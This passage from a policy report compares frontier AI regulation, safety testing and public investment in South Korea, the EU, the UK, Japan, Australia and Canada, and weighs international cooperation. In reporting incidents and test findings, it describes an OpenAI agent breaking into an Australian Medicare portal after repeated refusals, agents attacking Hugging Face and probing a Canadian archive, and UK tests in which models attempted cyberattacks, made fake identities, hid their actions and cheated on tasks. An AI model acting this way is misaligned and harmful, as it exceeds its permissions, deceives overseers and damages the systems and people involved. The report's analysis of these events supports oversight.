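This amount of computation is above the EU's threshold but only a seventh of South Korea's. Using 10,000 chips, even if they were no faster, would bring the total to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The South Korean state would then own shares in the developer of the first Korean model large enough to fall under the country's strictest rule, and the ministry running the programme would decide whether the rule applied. Ottawa would face a similar conflict of interest with Cohere.

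The original competition will continue with more emphasis on industrial uses, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who doubts that anyone will use the finalists' models once a better one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University replies that smaller models have their own uses, but warns against paying for the same data twice.

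### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

In France and Germany, the EU AI Act sets the duties for frontier developers, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must evaluate their models and report serious incidents.

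These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries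 of their training material. If the answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall a model. The Commission is also building secure facilities for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These matter because the right to evaluate a model is of little use without somewhere safe to run it. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. France also has a national institute for AI evaluation, set up in 2025 from existing public bodies, but it can't compel a developer to hand over a model.

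"Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, because the EU had just postponed the Act's largest set of duties. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The same amendments banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban has been in force since 2 December 2026.

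### French and German lobbying

France and Germany tried to weaken the rules for general-purpose models before the EU adopted them. In November 2023, when negotiations were almost finished, the two governments and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding duties for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. France had Mistral to protect, a developer founded in Paris earlier that year, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned against strict rules.

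They got only part of what they wanted. The final Act kept binding duties for the largest models but exempted most open-weight models from some documentation requirements. This helped Mistral, which had released several open-weight models. However, the exemption does not cover models above the higher compute threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that Mistral trained Large 2, released in July 2024, with about twice that much compute.

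Less than three months after the political deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument for protecting a European champion had also benefited an American company. If Canada exempted Cohere from a frontier AI law, a foreign investor or buyer could also benefit.

The lobbying continued after the Act became law. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause, but Mistral also signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act's rules for AI models. That November, France and Germany backed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

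### Public money in France and Germany

France has supported Mistral as an investor and a customer. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round in June 2023, and the French armed forces later signed an agreement to use the company's models. Bpifrance is also a partner in a planned 1.4 GW data centre campus near Paris, along with Mistral, Nvidia and MGX, an Emirati fund.

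The best-known French figure, the €109 billion for AI announced in February 2025, consists mainly of private pledges, many of them for foreign-backed data centres. The French government has put roughly €2.5 billion into its national AI strategy since 2018. France also hosts Alice Recoque, a supercomputer that will cost more than €500 million. The EU is paying half, and France and other countries are paying the rest.

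Germany has spent more on research and computing than on backing a single company. It promised €3 billion for AI in 2018 and raised the total to €5 billion in 2020. The EU and German governments split the €500 million cost of its JUPITER supercomputer, which Canadians can now apply to use. Much of the newer money comes from companies. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia are backing a €1 billion AI data centre in Munich, and Schwarz Group is financing Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha.

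### Did binding law prevent domestic development?

South Korea's record refutes the strongest form of this claim. The country passed its law in 2024 and produced eight notable AI models in 2025, up from one the year before, according to Stanford University figures that the science minister cites in The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed*. Development continued after the law took effect. The companies that refused to re-enter the competition did not blame the Act, and people in the industry cited the short notice and limited returns.

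Mistral also grew while the EU was writing and introducing its rules. In September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began, investors valued it at €11.7 billion. That was about twice Cohere's valuation at the time, although Canada had no general AI law. Aleph Alpha struggled, but it moved away from competing on large models in 2024, before the duties applied. Its founder said a European language model was not enough of a business by itself.

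The weaker claim, that the law made these companies smaller or slower than they would have been, is harder to test. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* argues that the EU's heavy compliance burden has slowed innovation, leaving Europe to regulate systems it does not build. But the United States was already ahead when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the Act, so the Act can't have created the gap, though it may have widened it.

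A survey offers some support for the critics. Frederico Costa of Amazon Web Services said that European companies spend about 40 percent of their technology budgets on compliance, and that those unsure of their duties plan to invest about 20 percent less in AI (심, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). Amazon has an interest in lighter rules, and the 40 percent figure covers far more than AI law. The 20 percent figure fits the argument that uncertainty deters investment, which was also a complaint about AIDA.

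Companies don't yet bear the full burden of either law. South Korea isn't issuing fines, the threshold for its frontier rule is above any model its teams have been able to train, and the EU's high-risk duties are a year away. Researchers won't be able to test the effects of those duties properly until 2028 and 2029, when they can compare companies that sell hiring or lending software in Europe with similar companies elsewhere.

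### Did it protect citizens?

Much less evidence supports this claim. Rejected job applicants in South Korea have had new legal protection since January, but the ministry has barely begun to enforce it. Those in Germany must wait until December 2027 for the AI Act's protection, though EU privacy law already limits fully automated decisions.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during the first year of the European rules for frontier models. Developers already had a duty to manage the risk, but the Commission could not yet punish them for failing to do so. Enforceable rules may still work, but the unenforced duty did not prevent a serious incident, and South Korea's grace period creates the same weakness.

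Enforcement has at least let the Commission question developers faster. It sent formal requests less than two months after the attack, and it can fine companies for misleading answers. Ottawa still has no comparable power, and it relied on a research lab to learn about the agent that probed Library and Archives Canada. The developers' answers to the Commission are not public, so outsiders can't judge whether anything changed.

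Some European protection also came from the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 the European Commission used it to open an investigation into X over sexual images made with Grok. This supports Canada's decision to deal with deepfakes through Bill C-34.

Ordinary Europeans can also do little to help enforce the frontier rules. The public complaints tool excludes the duties for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and insiders can report anonymously, but someone harmed by a chatbot can't use either route. A Canadian frontier law could easily let the public complain too.

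The best early evidence that the EU's rules protect people would be a developer fixing, delaying or withdrawing a model because of an AI Office evaluation. The EU will have shown that it can collect documents, but not that it can make models safer, if the office has completed no evaluations by August 2027, a year after it gained the power to conduct them.

### What Canada can copy

Canada lacks the main advantage behind each policy. Its market is too small to give it the EU's leverage over AI developers. It could still benefit from that leverage by requiring developers to send it copies of the safety information they already give the European Commission, although some of this information might need confidentiality agreements.

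South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a component that Nvidia's AI chips need. Canada has nothing comparable to offer a chip supplier. South Korea also has large industrial groups that can pay for AI laboratories and use the laboratories' models in their own businesses. A Canadian elimination contest would have one obvious entrant, and a losing startup might not survive long enough to try again.

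A South Korean model can attract customers by handling Korean better than foreign models do, but most Canadians work in English, the language American models handle best. A Canadian model would need another advantage, such as privacy or knowledge of Canadian law.

Ottawa could copy South Korea's practice of testing the models it funds and publishing the results. Before each payment to Cohere, the government could publish an independent benchmark score and the results of trials in which hospital and government staff use the model for their own work. It should avoid a target like 95 percent of the best model's performance, because that target moves whenever a foreign company releases a better model. A fixed list of tasks that a Canadian hospital or ministry must be able to do without a foreign supplier would be easier to plan for and would show whether the money had bought a usable substitute.

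## Voluntary rules with public investment in the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia

The United Kingdom, Japan and Australia so far have no law that fines frontier developers for mismanaging severe risks. The United Kingdom relies on a testing institute with which developers cooperate voluntarily. Japan has a law that calls for companies to cooperate but includes no fines. Australia dropped a plan for binding rules in December 2025 and promised new ones eleven months later, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

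### How Britain gets models to test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and has no legal power to compel a developer that refuses. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employed more than 100 technical staff and signed access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the British science department. The institute received £240 million (about $440 million) in the 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is more than four times the total Canada has committed to CAISI.

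In return, the institute tells developers about the faults it finds, so they can fix them before the public gets the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. They also say that it has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Several other national institutes use the institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, which makes it easier for them to repeat one another's tests.

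The public can't tell how complete the testing is. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each provided their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such matters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company could therefore stop cooperating without the public finding out, as with Canada's voluntary agreements.

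### What the institute has learned

In April 2026 AISI tested whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview could take over a company's computer network. Its testers built a simulated network and divided the attack into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. They estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

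The result shows that a model could carry out a long attack without human help, which a test of short, separate questions would have missed. But ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected bank.

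Because the AI Security Institute has been testing models for three years, it can also measure how quickly they improve. Their success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The institute has since found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. That trend is more useful to network defenders for planning than a single test result, which soon goes out of date.

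In some other tests, which looked for behaviour nobody had requested, AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, according to Eastern Eye. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's research on how models "cheat", for example by breaking the rules of a task. The research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve.

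### The American hold on British testing

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Seventeen days later, the Telegraph reported that Britain had regained access. The hold may have lasted longer than the time between the two reports.

British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to models in general, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but it did lack one important model, Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the institute wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate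 AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Narayan lobbied the US government to reverse its position, and said a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland had helped. On 12 October he announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI, the best-funded institute of its kind, had regained access through diplomacy and could lose it the same way. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on other countries' technology.

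### Britain's postponed AI bill

The UK Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After more than two years in office, it has not introduced them, and the government has repeatedly delayed the planned consultation. One witness told a parliamentary committee that the planned bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and might therefore do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

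On 14 September 2026, the UK's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broader law and a single AI regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) quotes its chair, Alex Sobel, as saying that no country yet has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose". The committee's main complaint was that British law applies mostly when someone uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than developers. Regulators can't test or block a system before release.

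Not everyone who gave evidence thought existing law was inadequate. The data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. This is a fair defence of privacy law, which already covers how companies use personal data, but it doesn't address the complaint about testing before release, because a model can be dangerous without misusing personal data. The government's deadline for replying has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

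In November, a second committee made a more detailed proposal. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model or stop a release. It recommends a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. That regulator could pause risky training and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This separation would let AISI remain a technical partner that developers are willing to talk to, while the regulator handled penalties.

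The government has chosen a smaller step for now. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In the critical opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. If she is right, the government could soon have the legal power to test models without passing the promised AI bill.

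A week before the amendment appeared, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the government's plans for placing no obligation on developers. She warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that a duty to report incidents might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and power companies. That would be a serious weakness, because a victim may not know that an AI agent caused an intrusion, while the developer has the agent's logs.

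### What Britain spends on its own AI industry

Britain spreads its support across many companies. The Sovereign AI Unit, set up in November 2025 with up to £500 million, invests in British AI firms. A minister told the House of Lords that a further £1.1 billion for AI hardware brings the total for sovereign AI to £1.6 billion (about $3 billion), according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2025 the government promised £1 billion to expand public research computing twentyfold by 2030. The first large machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened that July.

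Britain's voluntary rules and public investment have not produced a British-owned frontier developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. It still gives Britain a pool of researchers that a public testing institute can hire from.

Britain spends much more on AI safety than Canada does, relative to what each may invest in AI companies. AISI's £240 million is nearly half the Sovereign AI Unit's maximum budget, while CAISI's $102 million is about 6 percent of what Ottawa may invest in Cohere. In July 2026 the British government moved AISI to the Prime Minister's office and the Sovereign AI Unit to the business department, according to Computer Weekly. Officials who test models and those who invest in AI companies now report to different ministers. In Canada, CAISI is still part of the department whose minister defends the Cohere deal.

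### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no fines for refusing. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company guidance. The Act also created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister, which wrote a national plan that cabinet approved in December 2025. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still carry penalties.

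Supporters of this approach expected large companies to follow official guidance to protect their reputations. Two early cases are encouraging but weak evidence for this. In October 2025 Japanese ministers asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from copying anime characters, but OpenAI had already promised to give rights holders more control. In January 2026 the government asked X to prevent Grok from making sexualised images of real people. X had just announced new limits, and regulators abroad who could fine it were investigating, so Japan may have benefited from other countries' laws.

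Japan's safety institute, which opened in February 2024, writes testing guides and works with its foreign counterparts. It had only about 30 staff when the government decided in late 2025 to expand it. Like AISI, it can't compel a developer to provide a model.

State support for Japanese models is much larger. The GENIAC programme has paid for computing since 2024, and its first recipients included the Tokyo companies Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. That year the government also offered five companies up to ¥72.5 billion to build AI computing capacity. In December 2025 Japanese media reported plans for about ¥1 trillion (roughly $9 billion) over five years for a new domestic developer that would involve SoftBank and Preferred Networks.

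The results so far show how little a light law achieves without enough compute. Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens in 2024. By the usual estimate:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Japanese model's training compute was about an eighth of the EU's threshold and an eightieth of California's. Japan had no general AI law at the time, and its copyright law was unusually permissive for developers, so regulation can't explain why the model was so small. Its makers had far fewer chips and much less money than their American competitors.

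### Australia changes its mind twice

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models. They included risk management, testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had worked out where existing law fell short. The government then dropped them in its national AI plan of December 2025. According to *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the government would instead "update and introduce targeted laws where needed", an approach close to Canada's current one.

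The government had announced an AI Safety Institute a week earlier. Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* describes it as a technical and coordinating body that would work with existing regulators. The institute's initial funding was A$29.9 million, roughly a sixteenth of AISI's settlement. The national plan included no large new programme of public computing, and Australia has no state-backed developer comparable to Cohere or Mistral.

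In July 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI, but at first these mostly covered AI's economic effects. A new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was to set rules on data centres' energy and water use, and to protect copyright. In a separate list of safety priorities, the government promised a duty of care for online services and a review of surveillance pricing, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

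The breach that changed the policy had already happened by then, but Australia did not know about it. In June an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system, after the site had refused it access several times. The agent opened files that were not public and wrote data to an internal server. Investigators have found no sign that it took personal information. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a public inbox, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

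On 10 November Albanese promised a law for frontier developers. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not decided which models the law would cover or when it would take effect. It expects to introduce a bill in early 2027.

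A government review of the breach also suggested making it a crime for a company to develop a model that does harm if the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This could discourage companies from fulfilling their duty to report incidents, because their own reports might become evidence against them. The review recommended looking at protections for companies that report, but Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement set no limit on how the government could use the information.

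### Whether voluntary access is enough

The case for the British approach is that expertise has to come before enforcement. A government with strong legal powers and few experts could have demanded Anthropic's own reports on Mythos Preview, but it couldn't have built the simulated network or judged whether Anthropic's tests were hard enough. Australia risks ending up in this position. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government's plan provided for people to test models and investigate incidents. Under an agreement signed in May, Australia's institute can learn from AISI, but it will need its own testers once evaluations become compulsory.

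The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, however, argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when officials and a company disagree about safety. The committee is right on all three points, but a law would fix some of these problems better than others.

Legislation would probably help least with access. Even if Britain had had a legal right to test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would still have faced the White House's request. Britain could have banned the model until AISI had tested it, but a ban would have had little effect on a company that wasn't offering the model there anyway. A legal right works better against a developer that is merely reluctant, because such a developer usually wants to sell in Britain. It would also make any refusal public.

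A legal duty would do the most good for disclosure. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the US government stopped OpenAI from telling Australia about the breach, and the company eventually did. A deadline with a penalty would probably have produced a proper report much sooner. AISI's tests could not have replaced that report because they measure how a model behaves in a laboratory and do not track where a developer's agents have already been.

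The third complaint is harder to judge. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, argued that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But the government won't confirm which models the institute tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined Grok or looked for this fault. If the institute had found the fault, it could only have advised xAI to fix it, because requiring a fix would have taken a regulator with the power to delay a release.

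Voluntary access lets a country learn what models can do if it has skilled testers and good relations with Washington, but it isn't enough for finding out about accidents or stopping a dangerous release.

### The seven countries compared

| Country | Duties on frontier developers | Who tests, and with what power | Public money for compute | Who the state backs | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
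| Canada | None; chatbot bill in committee, December 2026 | CAISI, by agreement, since November 2024 | About $2.8 billion, 2024–2026 | Cohere, up to $1.6 billion, October 2026; LawZero, September 2026 | Joined the Paris declaration on testing, November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | None; AI incident clause tabled October 2026 | AISI, by agreement, since November 2023 | £1 billion for research computing, promised 2025 | Many firms, up to £500 million, since November 2025 | American hold on testing reported September 2026, lifted October |
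| Japan | Duty to cooperate, without fines, since September 2025 | Safety institute, by agreement, since February 2024 | Up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies, 2024 | Preferred Networks, SoftBank and others; about ¥1 trillion planned, December 2025 | Government asked X to restrain Grok, January 2026 |
| Australia | None; bill expected early 2027 | Safety institute, by agreement, since 2026; compulsory tests proposed November 2026 | No large new programme in the December 2025 plan | No national model developer | Guardrails dropped December 2025; binding rules promised November 2026 |
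| South Korea | Risk management above 10²⁶ FLOP, since January 2026; most fines deferred | Safety institute; minister can inspect, since January 2026 | 3.9 trillion won planned from 2027 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, as of October 2026 | Strongest model eliminated from state competition, August 2026 |
| France | EU duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission, which can compel access since August 2026 | Part of a supercomputer costing over €500 million | Mistral, since June 2023 | Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, September 2025 |
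| Germany | Same as France | Same as France | Half of a €500 million supercomputer, open since 2025 | No single German company; LawZero, September 2026 | Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, April 2026 |

Regulation plausibly explains why the European Commission could formally question developers, while Canada and Australia each did not learn for months that an AI agent had attacked a government website. The EU's market size, which gives it more leverage, may also explain part of the difference.

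Countries with similar frontier AI rules have had different results because of other factors. France and Germany have the same frontier AI law, but France's Mistral grew while Germany's Aleph Alpha stopped competing on large models. Britain and Australia both relied on voluntary cooperation until this autumn, but Britain had started testing two years earlier and spent far more on it.

Shortages of capital and chips are more likely than AI regulation to explain why none of the seven has a developer that matches the American leaders. Japan and Canada had no binding AI law, and South Korea's frontier rule has never applied to a Korean model, but developers in all three had far less compute than the largest American companies. Energy supply also differs. France has surplus nuclear power to offer data centres, while Australia will require large ones to pay for new power supplies.

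Seven countries are too few to separate these causes, particularly since a country's industry also shapes its law. France tried to weaken the EU's rules partly because it had Mistral to protect. Australia, which has no national developer to object, is now proposing strict duties for frontier developers.

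## Working jointly with other middle powers

None of the seven countries can spend as much as the largest American developers, and only the two EU members have much legal leverage over those companies. Carney (2026) proposed dealing with both weaknesses together in *Davos 2026*, a speech to the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026. He argued that "collective investments in resilience are cheaper than everyone building their own fortresses" and that shared standards reduce fragmentation. He said that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon does so from weakness and competes with its peers to be the most accommodating. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers".

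If he is right, cooperation would ease the conflict between protection and domestic capacity. Each country would pay a smaller share of the cost of building AI, and developers would find it harder to ignore rules that several markets shared. So far, most of what Canada has signed commits it only to further talks.

### What the agreements commit anyone to

Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance on 14 February 2026, along with a declaration of intent on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists secure computing infrastructure, research, commercialisation and talent as priorities but gives no budget or deadline. The two governments later invested in LawZero and backed Cohere's growth after its merger with Aleph Alpha. Their ministers discussed building on both deals in Berlin in November,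 according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). The February declaration had already named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation, so the Alliance may have helped bring about that investment, but its role in the merger is less clear.

Norway is considering joining because it wants "robust options" in large language models and other digital tools, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026). Finland has agreed to explore joining. By early November neither appeared to have joined.

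The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) and *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) share whole passages. In both, ministers commit to "explore" working together on subjects such as computing capacity. The Finnish text also mentions frontier models with safety as a design principle, but it names no project or sum of money, so a government could honour it by holding a few meetings. The Prime Minister of Canada counts agreements or joint statements with 12 partners between March 2025 and June 2026. This total reflects how widely Canada has looked for partners, but it is little evidence of what Canada has gained.

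The international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, first met in November 2024. Its name has since changed to refer to measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, which helps them see when a difference in method has changed the outcome. CAISI's tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu were part of this work.

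Membership does not entitle an institute to access to a model. Britain, for example, could not test Mythos 5.1 in September. A lack of money does not explain this, because the American testing centre gets early access to models on about US$10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Canada has gained the most from sharing computers. On 30 October it became the 39th country to join the EU's supercomputing program, according to ServerNews' *К европейской суперкомпьютерной программе EuroHPC JU присоединилась Канада*. Host countries and their partners help pay for the machines and get computing time in return. Solomon told BetaKit that Canada was open to adding its own public supercomputer to the network.

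Even this arrangement depends partly on the United States, because about 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic passes through that country. A Montréal researcher's data could cross American territory on its way to a computer in Germany. Canada and the EU have agreed to take the first steps towards a new transatlantic cable, which would reduce this dependence.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

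In September 2026, Carney and Solomon proposed a "global technology stability board" for AI, modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Carney became the FSB's chairman in November 2011 and later won a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*.

The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis. It brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China, along with international bodies. Its members decide by consensus.

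Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the Financial Stability Board (FSB) committee that monitors risks. In April, the FSB was collecting members' information about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model to share the findings with other regulators, according to Claims Journal (2026).

Members then agree on recommendations, and each country decides how to put them into its own rules. In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI, and "strongly encouraged" their boards and senior managers to consult them. Officials from other countries later review whether a member has kept its commitments. The FSB publishes their findings but cannot fine a country or a bank.

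A refusal by one large member can therefore weaken everyone's rules. Bank regulators had agreed on January 2023 as the deadline to start applying the last of the capital standards that followed the financial crisis, but the United States missed it. In 2025 Canada's banking regulator suspended part of its own rollout, citing uncertainty about when other countries would act. Canada had the legal power to proceed, but it did not want its banks to bear a cost that their competitors had avoided.

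### What would carry over to AI

The FSB's system for sharing warnings would suit AI well. If OpenAI had reported the June breach in Australia to a common body, Canada could have searched its own logs months earlier for the same behaviour. Peer review would also work. Reviewers could check how many models CAISI received before release, whether it published its results, and how the government responded to them.

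Solomon told reporters that the new board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity. By contrast, the FSB leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. A board that tested models would need evaluators, secure computers and access to the models, so it would resemble a jointly owned version of Britain's AI institute more than the FSB.

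The FSB also relies on national regulators that already have legal power. If it recommends a safeguard for banks, Canada's federal banking regulator can require Canadian banks to adopt it. But nobody in Canada could order OpenAI to comply if an AI board recommended that developers report every attempted break-in by their agents within three days. Parliament would therefore still need to pass a law for frontier developers, even if Canada joined the board.

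Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, proposes a body with more force. Trager (2026) argues in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a translation of his Foreign Affairs article, that the United States and China are unlikely to agree on a binding treaty soon, but that a standard-setting organisation is realistic. His proposal draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short, which banks then avoid.

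An AI body could similarly certify countries that write its safety standards into law and encourage members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. It would not send inspectors into companies, and a summit declaration could create it within months, according to a summary by Actualno, a Bulgarian news site.

The trade penalty would be hard to use against the United States. Canada, Germany and Japan need American models and chips more than American developers need any one of those markets. If members restricted trade with the United States because it failed certification, they would subject themselves to the kind of cut-off they suffered in June. It would be safer to require certification only for models that governments buy, and to exempt urgent uses such as cyber defence.

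### Who supports the board

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said Europe will work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, supports putting AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and wants more international testing, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

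Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have gone further, proposing compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. All this support is for international oversight in general and doesn't commit any of these governments to Canada's design.

Trump has rejected international guardrails. China's position is less clear. Carney met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, and Canada said the two leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

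On 3 December Solomon said that setting up the board had become "more urgent". Global News reported that when asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, he did not answer directly and said Canada was working with its allies. The board remains a proposal, with no announced members, budget or opening date.

### The cost of a joint laboratory

Middle powers could even build a frontier model together and share the cost. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a "CERN for AI" that would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pay according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote a related proposal later that year, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

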